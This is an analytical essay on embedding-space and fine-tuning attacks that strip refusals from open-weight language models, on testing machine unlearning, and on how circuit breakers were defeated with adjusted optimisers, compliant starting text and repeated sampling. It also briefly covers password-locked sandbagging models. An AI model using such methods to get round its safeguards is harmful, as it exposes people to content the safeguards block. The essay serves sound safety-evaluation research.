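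| Prefilling | None | An opening for each answer | One answer |
| Ready-made copy | A download | Nothing | Permanent |

### Would an attacker bother with vectors?

An attacker who has the weights could fine-tune the model instead of attacking its embeddings. Schwinn and colleagues argue that their attack takes less compute than fine-tuning, needs no examples of harmful answers, and requires only a single harmful request. It also leaves the weights unchanged.

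The lower cost wouldn't bring in many new attackers, even if the percentage saving is large, because every method is cheap. If someone can edit a 70-billion-parameter model for less than five dollars, few people who can afford to run such a model will find the edit too expensive.

The attack needs no harmful answers, which gives it a small advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage is small because collections of harmful conversations are public, and Schwinn and colleagues used one. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless, and their own method needs no harmful answers either.

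An embedding attack leaves the weights unchanged, which could help an attacker who has to get past someone else's checks. Yuan and colleagues present their embedding-poisoning results as a challenge to safety work that protects only a model's parameters. But a person running a model at home has nobody checking the weights, and could also leave the files unchanged by removing the refusal direction while the model runs. Embedding attacks have a clear advantage mainly when the attacker controls the input but not the model, for example on a server that accepts embeddings.

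So the objection mostly holds. For someone who wants a model that never refuses, a ready-made copy or a one-time edit is more convenient than inserting vectors into every input. Leaving the weights unchanged is more useful to a researcher, who can test the released model without worrying that further training has taught it something new.

Arditi and colleagues make the same kind of argument about their own method. They accept that it makes removing refusals marginally easier, but don't think it substantially changes the risk of releasing weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. This seems right for one paper, but researchers can repeat the argument for every new method. Each method seems a minor addition to the earlier ones, yet together they have replaced a training project with an automatic tool. For someone deciding whether to release a model, the useful comparison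 is between releasing it with all these methods available and not releasing it.

### Safeguards for released weights

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests for knowledge but leaves the knowledge itself in place. Fine-tuning, editing and embedding-space attacks all suppress the refusal without having to supply the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath, and reports that attackers can consistently undo existing protections against tampering within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

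Even if a developer made refusals withstand every possible input vector, the released model would not be secure, because an attacker would use one of the other methods with about the same effort. The developer also can't fix the problem after release, since no one can recall downloaded copies.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering the training data. They used biology that could be relevant to weapons as their test case and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A simple filter first searched each document for listed terms. In the full version, documents with at least two of these terms then went to a small classifier, which selected the ones to remove. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

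The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The filtered models did poorly on it, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant text. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Schwinn and colleagues had needed only 50 steps to remove most of Llama 2's refusals. The difference makes sense because teaching a model a subject is harder than suppressing its habit of refusing.

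Still, 300 million tokens is not a lot. It is about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens in the models' original training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives

$$6 \times 6.9 \times 10^9 \times 3 \times 10^8 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. One modern data-centre processor can do that in less than a day. A determined attacker could afford much more, so the main obstacle is probably finding enough suitable text and knowing what to look for. That obstacle would stop many people who can run an automatic tool, but not a well-funded group with its own experts.

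Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using the missing material if an attacker puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search engine. Circuit breakers helped with this, but no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

The models were small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered models reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. A larger model might work out some of the missing material from related subjects. Filtering is also poorly suited to harms that require no special knowledge. To write a cruel limerick about a neighbour, a model needs only rhyme and some idea of what hurts people, and removing those from the training data would ruin the model.

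Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's safeguards survive later changes to its weights, often by simulating such changes during training. O'Brien and colleagues considered TAR, a well-known method of this kind, but left it out because it is compute-intensive and delicate. In earlier tests, TAR had struggled to resist fine-tuning and had made models less fluent and less capable in other areas. O'Brien and colleagues instead compared filtering with circuit breakers, both alone and combined with training against attacks on the model's internal states. These methods initially suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering did, but held up for a much shorter time under fine-tuning.

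Before releasing a model, a developer can also test the worst case by assuming that attackers will remove the safeguards and measuring what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this for its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it performed worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI rated o3 below its "High" risk level in both areas.

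This kind of test measures something more useful than whether the model refuses, though it doesn't make the model harder to misuse. Its main weakness is that the testers have to guess how well future attackers will do. Attackers with better training methods, data or tools could get more capability out of the same weights years later, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

How much this matters depends on what open models can do. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues wrote that a successful attack on the chat assistants of the time had modest consequences. By 2025, some developers of closed models were more concerned. O'Brien and colleagues cite Anthropic, which couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent.

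The same paper puts open models only six to twelve months behind closed ones, based on estimates from 2024. If that gap has held, open models would have reached the general ability of those 2025 systems by about mid-2026. A model trained on filtered data could match a closed one on most tasks and still lack knowledge of weapons. But the developer would have to filter the data before training, because none of the safeguards added later has lasted as long.

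## Whether the answer comes from the model or from the attack

Removing knowledge from a model is in principle a stronger safeguard than training it to refuse, because a model can't reveal information it doesn't contain. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. To check whether unlearning worked, researchers attack the model and see whether it still produces the knowledge.

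Embedding-space attacks are awkward for testing whether a model has forgotten something, because free vectors can carry a lot of information. The optimiser can build the answer into the vectors, so that the model outputs a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. Answer-forcing means making a model output content that the attack's vectors supplied. A test that allows it can't be used to determine whether the model has forgotten anything.

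### How much text one vector can dictate

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output an attacker can control. He added a freely chosen change to the vectors of the first $a$ input tokens, right after the embedding layer, and optimised it until the model produced a target of $t$ tokens exactly. The input and the target were both random tokens, so the model couldn't have memorised the target. He then estimated $t_{\max}$, the target length at which half of the attacks succeed:

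$$t_{\max} = \kappa \, \frac{f a}{n}$$

Here $f$ is the share of each vector's entries that the attacker may change, and $n is the number of input-target pairs on which the same change has to work. $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate by fully controlling one vector. For Pythia 1.4B, an open research model, $\kappa$ is about 128. An attacker who controls half the entries of two vectors and needs the same change to work on four inputs can dictate about 128 × 0.5 × 2 / 4 = 32 tokens after each input.

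Fort also calculated how many bits of input the attacker needs to control one bit of output. With $d$ numbers per vector, $p$ = 16 bits per number and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this is

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

| Model | Numbers per vector ($d$) | Output tokens per vector ($\kappa$) | Input bits per output bit ($\chi$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
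| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

Fort expected $\kappa$ to grow in proportion to $d$ and emphasises how little $\chi$ varies. Both roughly hold within the Pythia family, but Phi-1 requires three times as many input bits as Pythia 1.4B, although their vectors have the same length. The law is therefore only a rough guide to other models. If $\chi$ for Llama 2 7B is between 15 and 49, one free vector could dictate about 90 to 290 tokens, far more than the few needed for the name of a fictional wizard's godfather.

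Typed text gives an attacker much less control than vectors do. On Pythia 70M, Fort needed to replace about eight tokens to force a single output token. When he attacked the same model with vectors, he saw no loss of strength with up to 100 random tokens between the attack and the target. With 2,000 tokens between them, one vector still controlled about eight output tokens.

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found something similar on Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used strings of random letters, digits and symbols as targets. One vector could force the model to output 150 characters, and ten could force over 400. Some runs got stuck, and the team had to restart them from different values. They lacked the computing power to try longer strings, so these figures aren't upper limits.

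However, a set of vectors that can carry an answer doesn't necessarily contain it. In both experiments, the target was the exact text the researchers wanted, so optimization could encode that text in the vectors. If the target is only "Sure, the answer is", the final vectors depend on the question, this opening, the starting vectors and the model's weights. If the first three contain nothing about the answer, a correct answer has to come from the weights or from luck.

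### A model trained to forget Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues used targets of this second kind on a version of Llama 2 7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter books. They had GPT-4 write 55 questions with short answers, along with an affirmative opening for each, and checked by hand that the openings didn't reveal the answers. For a question about Harry's two best friends, the opening seems to have been "Certainly, Harry's two best friends are". They counted an attempt as correct if the output contained the right keyword, which was never used in the optimisation.

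Without an attack, the unlearned model named the friends as Sarah and Tom. It answered 2 of the 55 questions correctly (3.6%). Under the best attacks it answered 17 correctly (30.9%), compared with 19 (34.5%) for the original Llama 2.

These results include a second technique, which Schwinn and colleagues call a multi-layer attack. Normally the model computes next-token scores only after the last of the 32 layers. The multi-layer attack applies the same output step to the vector after every layer:

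$$T^{\,l} = \arg\max_j \; \big[U(h^{\,l})\big]_j$$

where $h^l$ is the vector after layer $l$, $U$ is the output step and $T^l$ is the highest-scoring token. The last layer's token goes into the text as usual. The tokens from the earlier layers form 31 additional strings, and the researchers search these for the keyword too. The idea is that unlearning might have changed only the last few layers, so that the answer appears partway through the network and then disappears.

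This idea has only weak support. The last layer produced the most correct answers, and the first 16 layers produced none. In a test on new questions, decoding all layers raised the score of a one-vector attack from 23.8% to 28.6%, which is two more questions out of 42. Some of this gain could come from having more strings to search. Two earlier methods that read answers out of intermediate layers without an attack scored 7.2% and 9.0%.

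Using more vectors made the results worse:

| Attack | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vectors for each question | 25.5% | 21.8% | 20% |
| One universal set | 30.9% | 30.9% | 25.5% |

Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. An attack with 20 vectors has more ways to make the opening likely, some of which damage the model's ability to continue sensibly. They found that larger changes to the vectors were associated with less fluent text and fewer correct answers. A universal attack has to work on many questions, so it can't rely on tricks that work on only one.

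The pattern is also mild evidence against answer-forcing. By Fort's law, 20 vectors can control 20 times as much text as one, so longer attacks should have done better if the vectors were supplying the answers. The differences are small, though, and the individual attack got only three fewer questions right with 20 vectors than with one.

### Repeated sampling does nearly as well

Schwinn and colleagues also questioned the unlearned model without changing its input. They drew 100 answers per question, sampling each token from the ten most likely at a high temperature, which makes the less likely ones come up more often. At least one answer was correct for 27.8% of the questions. (This matches 15 out of 54 questions but no whole number out of 55, so one question may have been left out.) The best embedding-space attack beat plain sampling by about two questions.

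Sampling can't insert information into the model, so its results are good evidence that some of the knowledge survived. They also mean that the attack adds little to this much simpler test, at least on this model.

The comparison with the original model is less informative than it looks, because the original's 34.5% comes from one answer per question, while the figures for sampling and for the attack are cumulative. The attack had 20 attempts per question according to the main text, or 100 according to the appendix. With 100 steps and 32 layers, there would be 3,200 strings to search for each keyword.

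Combining the attack with sampling raised the score to 38.2%, above the original model's. Unlearning is unlikely to have added knowledge of Harry Potter, so the difference presumably comes from the scoring. The original model would probably also do much better with 100 attempts, since questions such as what Hermione's last name is should be easy for a model trained on a large part of the web. We can therefore say that the unlearned model still had a good deal of the knowledge, but not that the attack recovered nearly all of what was lost.

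Other researchers, without using free vectors, reached the same conclusion about this model. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, report that the model did about as well as the original on their own Harry Potter questions. Chen and colleagues found that it revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when they put reworded questions into the usual chat format. They suspect that the unlearning overfitted to one question-and-answer layout. If so, the 3.6% depends partly on how Schwinn and colleagues formatted their questions.

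### Invented authors

Almost every large model was trained on text about Harry Potter, so it is hard to find one for comparison that wasn't. TOFU, a widely used test for unlearning, avoids this problem by using questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on these questions and answers, then try to make it unlearn some of them.

Schwinn and colleagues taught Llama 2 7B the whole set, then made it unlearn 1% of the set in two ways. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely. Gradient difference does the same and also trains it to keep the other answers. The attack used "Sure, the answer is" as its target for every question. They scored answers by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

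| Unlearning method | No attack | Separate vectors | Universal vectors | Universal vectors, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.48–0.52 |

The scores roughly doubled, but they measure how many words match the reference answer, so the model may not have recovered twice as many facts. If the reference answer is "Mara Quill was born in Lisbon" and the model writes "Mara Quill was born in Oslo", five of the six words match and the score is 0.83, although the answer is wrong. Unlearning can also damage a model's fluency, so an attack that only restored ordinary sentences about authors would raise the score.

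The scoring again favours the attack, since it uses several responses per question. Schwinn and colleagues describe the cumulative score as the minimum over these responses, but presumably mean the maximum, because the minimum would pick the worst answer.

Schwinn and colleagues don't report running the same attack on the ordinary Llama 2, which would have been a simple and useful control. Llama 2 came out before TOFU, so its training data can't include the invented authors. If the attack also raised that model's score to about 0.5, the result would mostly reflect fluency and format.

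### Putting the answer in the target

Chen and colleagues attacked the ordinary Llama 2, which had never learned the facts, as well as a version trained on TOFU and versions unlearned by seven methods. They counted how many free vectors it took to make each model give the correct answer, doubling the number after every failure up to a maximum of 16.

The attack needed an average of 3.07 vectors on the ordinary model, 2.95 on the trained one, and between 3.06 and 3.40 on the unlearned ones. None of the differences was statistically significant. The number varied a lot between questions, so a small real difference could have gone unnoticed. But an auditor who saw only these averages couldn't tell which model had learned about the authors.

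Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks with free vectors are too powerful to test unlearning, and they warn against declaring unlearning methods ineffective based on such attacks. Their experiment supports this for attacks that use the answer as the target, because it directly shows the attack forcing the answer.

Chen and colleagues' work doesn't settle whether the answer comes from the model or from the attack in Schwinn and colleagues' case, even though they cite that attack as one of those on which they based their own. A target such as "Sure, the answer is" doesn't give the optimiser the missing fact. Chen and colleagues mention targets that contain only an opening when they discuss token-level attacks, but they say it is unclear whether such targets could elicit specific unlearned passages, and leave the question to future work.

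Answer-forcing also matters little to an attacker who wants information, since they would need to have it already. But it can mislead someone testing a model, who has the answers and might put them into the attack's target text without realizing that the output may then come from the attack rather than the model.

The verdict also depends on how forgetting is defined. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some researchers only require an unlearned model to avoid producing the content, while others want it to reply "I don't know". Taken literally, the first requirement is impossible to meet against free vectors, because they can make even a model that never saw the content produce it. A useful test has to compare the unlearned model with one that lacks the knowledge.

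### Controls for answer-forcing

The two studies have almost opposite gaps:

| Control | Schwinn and colleagues, Harry Potter and TOFU | Chen and colleagues, TOFU |
|---|---|---|
| Target doesn't contain the answer | Yes | No |
| One universal set of vectors | Yes, in some tests | No |
| Questions held out from the optimisation | Yes, in some tests | No |
| Model that never learned the facts | No | Yes |

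A universal vector has to work on every question, so it has less room to encode individual answers, but it could still supply some of them. Fort's law implies that one vector with $\kappa$ = 128 could determine about two tokens for each of 55 questions, and some answers are that short.

Held-out questions are a much stronger control. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one vector on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions and tested it on the other 42. With this vector, the model answered 12 of them correctly (28.6%). The optimisation used neither these questions nor their answers, so it couldn't have stored the answers in the vector.

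Held-out questions can still share patterns with the ones used for optimisation, which is a problem in another experiment by Schwinn and colleagues. They took pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book and optimised universal vectors to make Llama 3 8B continue the first sentence of each pair with the second. After optimisation on 527 pairs, the ROUGE-1 score on 100 new pairs rose from 0.11 to 0.22, which they take as evidence that the attack can extract training data.

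But the targets here were real sentences from the book. The vectors could have encoded its style and common words, such as the main characters' names, which would raise the word overlap on any other page. A fair control would use a book published after the model was trained. If the score doubled there too, the vectors would be making the model imitate the author.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found such shared patterns in TOFU. They turned its facts into multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model's accuracy also rose on the remaining questions, even though knowing facts about one invented person shouldn't help with questions about another. Perhaps the correct options tend to sound different from the wrong ones. The training changed the model's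 weights, but free vectors could presumably learn the same kind of pattern.

**A control model** that never learned the facts would reveal both shared patterns and lucky guesses. Ideally, it would be the same model retrained without the relevant data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this the gold standard for classical unlearning but computationally infeasible for modern language models, so studies rely on substitutes. For invented facts, the ordinary model can serve as the control. For real knowledge, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on filtered data would be good candidates because they have unfiltered counterparts.

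Two easier controls would also help. One is to give the original model as many attempts as the unlearned one. The other is to test prefilling alone, as in the jailbreak tests, because "Certainly, Harry's two best friends are" might be enough to make the unlearned model produce the names.

The most informative experiment would combine the strengths of both studies. It would attack ordinary, TOFU-trained and unlearned versions of Llama 2 with the target "Sure, the answer is", give each the same number of attempts, and check whether the answers are factually correct instead of counting shared words. If the unlearned model did clearly better than the ordinary one, the extra correct answers would have to come from what it had learned before unlearning.

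### Tests that leave less room for new information

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, looked for hidden knowledge without embedding-space attacks. They mainly tested Zephyr 7B after unlearning with RMU, a method that makes the model's internal vectors noisy when a dangerous topic comes up. On WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test that O'Brien and colleagues also used, RMU had cut accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

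They got most of the accuracy back in several ways:

- Training on ten examples from outside the forgotten material raised it to 61.6%.
- Removing certain directions from the internal vectors, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusals, raised it to 64.7%.
- Setting fewer than 1% of the weights to zero raised it to 54.0%.
- A universal prefix of real tokens, optimised on six questions, raised it to 53.9%.

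Ten unrelated examples can hardly teach a model the answers to 1,273 biology questions. Deleting weights or directions is also unlikely to add facts, although in their main version the researchers used the original model to find the directions. These results are therefore better evidence that the knowledge survived than results from an attack that targets the answer itself.

NPO, an unlearning method that trains the model away from unwanted answers, held up better. The same four approaches brought it from 29.5% to between 40% and 53%. The model trained with NPO also lost more general ability, so damage to the model may explain part of the difference.

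Feng and colleagues doubt the result for the prefix because the prefix itself could have supplied the answers. A prefix of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, and they estimate that about 1,430 bits would be enough to store the answers behind a score of 55%. But as with free vectors, enough capacity does not show that the prefix stored the answers. The optimisation used only six questions, so it had no direct information about the other 1,267 answers.

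To support the argument, they trained a small Llama model on the test until it had memorised the answers, then optimised a prefix on this model using seven of the questions. When they gave the original model the entire test with the prefix in front of each question, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the prefix injected knowledge. The prefix might instead have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general, and so brought out biology knowledge already in the model. Trying the prefix on an unrelated multiple-choice test would help distinguish these explanations.

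The paper also overstates Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning result in one detail. It attributes an accuracy of 62.4% to training on five examples from outside the forgotten material, but those five came from the forgotten material itself. Training on the ten unrelated examples gave nearly the same accuracy, so the conclusion still holds.

Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information to the model as possible. For an embedding-space attack, this means using short, universal vectors and targets that don't contain the answer. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, notes that a model that fails to produce a forgotten answer may still give it a high probability. A tester could check this without optimising anything, by seeing whether the model gives "Sirius Black" a higher probability than an invented name of similar length.

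### Whether the answers are true

An answer can draw on knowledge stored in the weights and still contain errors. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether training the vectors towards an affirmative opening makes the model hallucinate more. The Harry Potter test is stricter than the usual scoring of jailbreaks because it requires the right keyword, but an answer can pass even if the rest of it is wrong.

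The printed examples show how an answer can contain the keyword along with errors. Asked for the village near Hogwarts, the attacked model correctly named Hogsmeade but placed it beside an enchanted forest also called Hogsmeade, which isn't in the books. Asked about the three-headed dog, it gave an emoji as the name, then mentioned supposed dogs in the second and third books before naming Fluffy.

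Łucki and colleagues saw a similar problem. Some of their prefixes got the unlearned model to discuss the biology questions again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the best test scores didn't always restore readable text, because the test only compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Feng and colleagues found that this kind of prefix nearly restored the original accuracy when they scored the letters but helped little when the model wrote out an answer.

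Cumulative scoring is reasonable for a tester who has the answer key and wants to know whether any trace of a fact remains. But if one output in 100 names the right godfather and the other 99 name different people with equal confidence, the attack succeeds under cumulative scoring while someone who doesn't know the answer learns almost nothing. They could take the most frequent name, but that works only if the correct one appears more often than any single wrong one. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) treats forgetting and resistance to extraction as separate things to evaluate, and a model can forget poorly while giving an attacker very little usable information.

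## Using the attack to check a robustness claim

A low attack success rate can mean that a defence is strong or that the attack was weak. An embedding-space attack helps tell the two apart because it can use any input vectors and follows the model's gradients. If the model still has a capability, the attack should be able to elicit it. When the attack fails, the tester should therefore check whether it was too weak before concluding that the defence is strong.

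### Why a low number is suspicious

An attack can prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, express this with bounds. Let $\delta^*(x)$ be the largest change in a model's output that any permitted change to the input $x$ can cause. An attack finds one such change, which gives a lower bound $\underline{\delta}(x)$, and a mathematical proof of robustness gives an upper bound $\overline{\delta}(x)$:

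$$\underline{\delta}(x) \le \delta^*(x) \le \overline{\delta}(x)$$

Proofs of this kind scale badly to large networks, so testers of language models usually have only the lower bound. If an attack succeeds on 10% of requests and the judge is right, at least 10% are vulnerable, but the true share could be as high as 100%.

Suppose that one defence in 20 really withstands unlimited vectors, and that a tester's attack fails on 30% of the defences that a better attack would break. After a failed attack, the chance that the defence is strong is only

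$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.3} \approx 15\%$$

If the attack fails on only 2% of the breakable defences, the chance rises to 72%. A failed attack is therefore much stronger evidence of robustness if the same attack reliably succeeds elsewhere, such as on the undefended model.

This reasoning assumes that the model still has the capability. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data had never learned the biology that was removed, so a failed attack on them may correctly indicate that the knowledge is absent. The reasoning also assumes that some input vectors can bring the capability out. The equivalent assumption clearly holds for an image classifier, because an attacker who can change the image without limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. No equally simple argument exists for a language model, because a defence could in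 principle leave knowledge in the weights but make it unreachable from any input.

A high success rate can mislead too, if the attack's target allows answer-forcing.

Removing a defence is one way to find out whether a capability has survived it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes models that answer questions well only if the prompt contains a password. The researchers added circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal state, to the locked behaviour. A method that had recovered 99% of the hidden ability from the ordinary locked model then recovered nothing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. But the password still unlocked the ability, and removing the circuit breakers restored the ordinary lock. Someone who had seen only the failed attempts could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

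### Masked gradients in image classifiers

Work on image classifiers taught researchers to distrust low attack success rates. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, meaning that the gradient no longer gave an attacker a useful direction for changing the image. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using only image changes within the limits each defence was designed to withstand.

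A defence that rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth shows how masking works. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a small change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and gradient descent stops. But 0.56 becomes 0.6, so a slightly larger change still reaches the model.

To get around this, Athalye and colleagues round normally on the forward pass, but compute the gradient on the backward pass as if rounding left its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. (PEZ, the method for finding readable prompts, handles rounding vectors to tokens similarly.) For defences that add randomness, they average the gradient over many random draws.

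Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the weights beats one that has it.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling finds successful inputs that the gradient missed.
- Raising the limit on the size of the change doesn't raise the success rate.

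The third sign is why embedding-space attacks can be used as a check. The fourth fits Dubey and colleagues' experiments, where random noise beat soft prompts. This is another reason to think their soft prompts were poorly optimised.

Later defences were tested better, but still not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers had used adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen defences, using well-known tools and simpler attacks than those in the original papers.

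Some of the original attacks used a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Others needed a different optimiser, more steps or more restarts. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that testers can't automate adaptive attacks. Running one standard embedding-space attack on every new defence is therefore not enough. Tramèr and colleagues also stress that a broken defence may contain a useful idea, but its developers need a strong test to show it.

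### How circuit breakers work

Circuit breakers are the best-known case of this problem in language models. Zou and colleagues developed them to avoid training against one attack after another. They reasoned that attacks get a model to start a harmful answer in different ways, but that the model's internal state while writing the answer is the same each time. A defence that disrupts this state should then work against any attack.

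Their main method, representation rerouting, uses one set of harmful texts and another of ordinary conversations. A frozen copy of the model provides the original internal vectors, $h$. The model in training produces new ones, $h'$, and a small number of added weights learn to minimise

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\max\big(0,\cos(h_{\text{harm}}, h'_{\text{harm}})\big) + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\big\|h_{\text{ok}} - h'_{\text{ok}}\big\|_2$$

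where $t$ is the current step, $T$ the total number of steps and $\alpha$ a constant. The first term pushes the vectors for harmful text away from their original direction until the two are at right angles. If the original vector is (3, 4), a new vector of (4, −3) brings this term to zero. The second term keeps the vectors for ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

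Llama 3 normally refuses harmful requests, so requests alone would have produced few harmful internal states to train on. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests and kept only the harmful answers. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one data-centre processor.

The defence had little effect on ordinary use. Llama 3 8B's average on a set of standard tests fell from 68.8% to 68.3%, though the model declined or garbled 6.2% of a sample of harmless requests, up from 2.2%.

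The reported results for circuit breakers against attacks were very good. GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3 and from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral 7B. Prefilling's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The embedding-space attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests to the protected Mistral and 9.6% of requests to the protected Llama 3.

The same results suggested that this attack was weak. On the undefended Llama 3, its success rate was only 80.4%, lower than that of prefilling. On the protected Mistral, it did worse than PAIR, which reached 23.3%. PAIR uses another language model to reword the request and doesn't need the weights, so this result resembles the second warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. The match isn't exact, since PAIR can change the request itself while the embedding-space attack only added vectors to it. Still, an unlimited attack with full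 access to the model should rarely do worse than rewording.

### Three changes to the attack

Schwinn and Geisler changed the attack in three ways and kept the original paper's code and its judge, the HarmBench model. They report that they did no tuning.

Schwinn and Geisler first replaced plain gradient descent with signed steps, because the original attack was very sensitive to its step size. Zou and colleagues had observed that internal vectors often grow dramatically when a circuit breaker trips. If the gradient also varies a lot in size, a step proportional to it will be too large in some places and too small in others. Taking the gradient's sign avoids this, which may be why the change helped, though Schwinn and Geisler didn't test that explanation.

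Schwinn and Geisler also changed the starting vectors, from the embeddings of a row of x's to those of an ordinary sentence that asked the model to follow instructions and presented the writer as a researcher. When they kept the original start, the models produced the agreeable opening and then went on writing x's. Some of the original failures may therefore have been cases where the attack overcame the refusal but ruined the answer.

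Finally, they generated an answer every five steps, up to 20 per request, and counted a request as broken if the judge rated any answer harmful.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 57.8% | 12.4% |
| No defence, original attack | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| Circuit breakers, no attack | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Circuit breakers, original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Circuit breakers, new optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
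| Circuit breakers, also judging up to 20 answers | 100% | 100% |

To check the judge, Schwinn and Geisler read 20 random answers for both models and found one that the judge had wrongly called harmful, though other answers to the same request were harmful. They also read 20 answers that the judge had rated as failures and found that three were successes. They conclude that the judge probably didn't inflate the result.

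### How much the 100% shows

Extra attempts alone could explain the jump from about 50% to 100%. With 20 independent attempts per request at its original success rate, the original attack would have broken about 87% of the requests on Llama 3 and 97% on Mistral. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual figures would probably have been lower. The rise from 9.6% to 51.7% is better evidence of a stronger attack, because it came before the last change, which allowed 20 answers per request.

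Schwinn and Geisler report the two changes together, so it isn't clear how much of that rise came from the optimiser and how much from the starting text. The text asked the model to comply, so it could have worked as a jailbreak by itself. They could have tested this by adding the text to each request without optimising anything. The text alone probably had little effect, because a collection of human-written jailbreaks had succeeded on only 6.8% of requests to the protected Mistral and on none to the protected Llama 3. It probably helped mainly by stopping the models from repeating x's.

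The manual check is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. With one error in 20 answers, the judge's real error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. Cumulative scoring also counts an attack as successful if any of the 20 answers to a request is judged harmful, so a single wrong "harmful" label can change the result, while a wrong "harmless" label rarely does because 19 other answers remain. Reading the most harmful answer to each request would have been more useful.

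A later test suggests that the result depends heavily on the judge. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) attacked the same protected Llama 3 with six settings and kept the most harmful answer to each request. The HarmBench judge counted the attack as successful on 90% of requests, while StrongREJECT, which gives graded scores, counted only 29%. On the undefended model the two judges nearly agreed, at 100% and 90%.

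Simko and colleagues explain that the HarmBench judge's verdict often depends on an answer's first few words, even if the rest is nonsense. Circuit breakers seem to produce many such answers, so some of those counted in Schwinn and Geisler's 100% may have been useless to an attacker. But the 29% isn't an upper limit, because it was measured with six attempts per request and a different optimiser.

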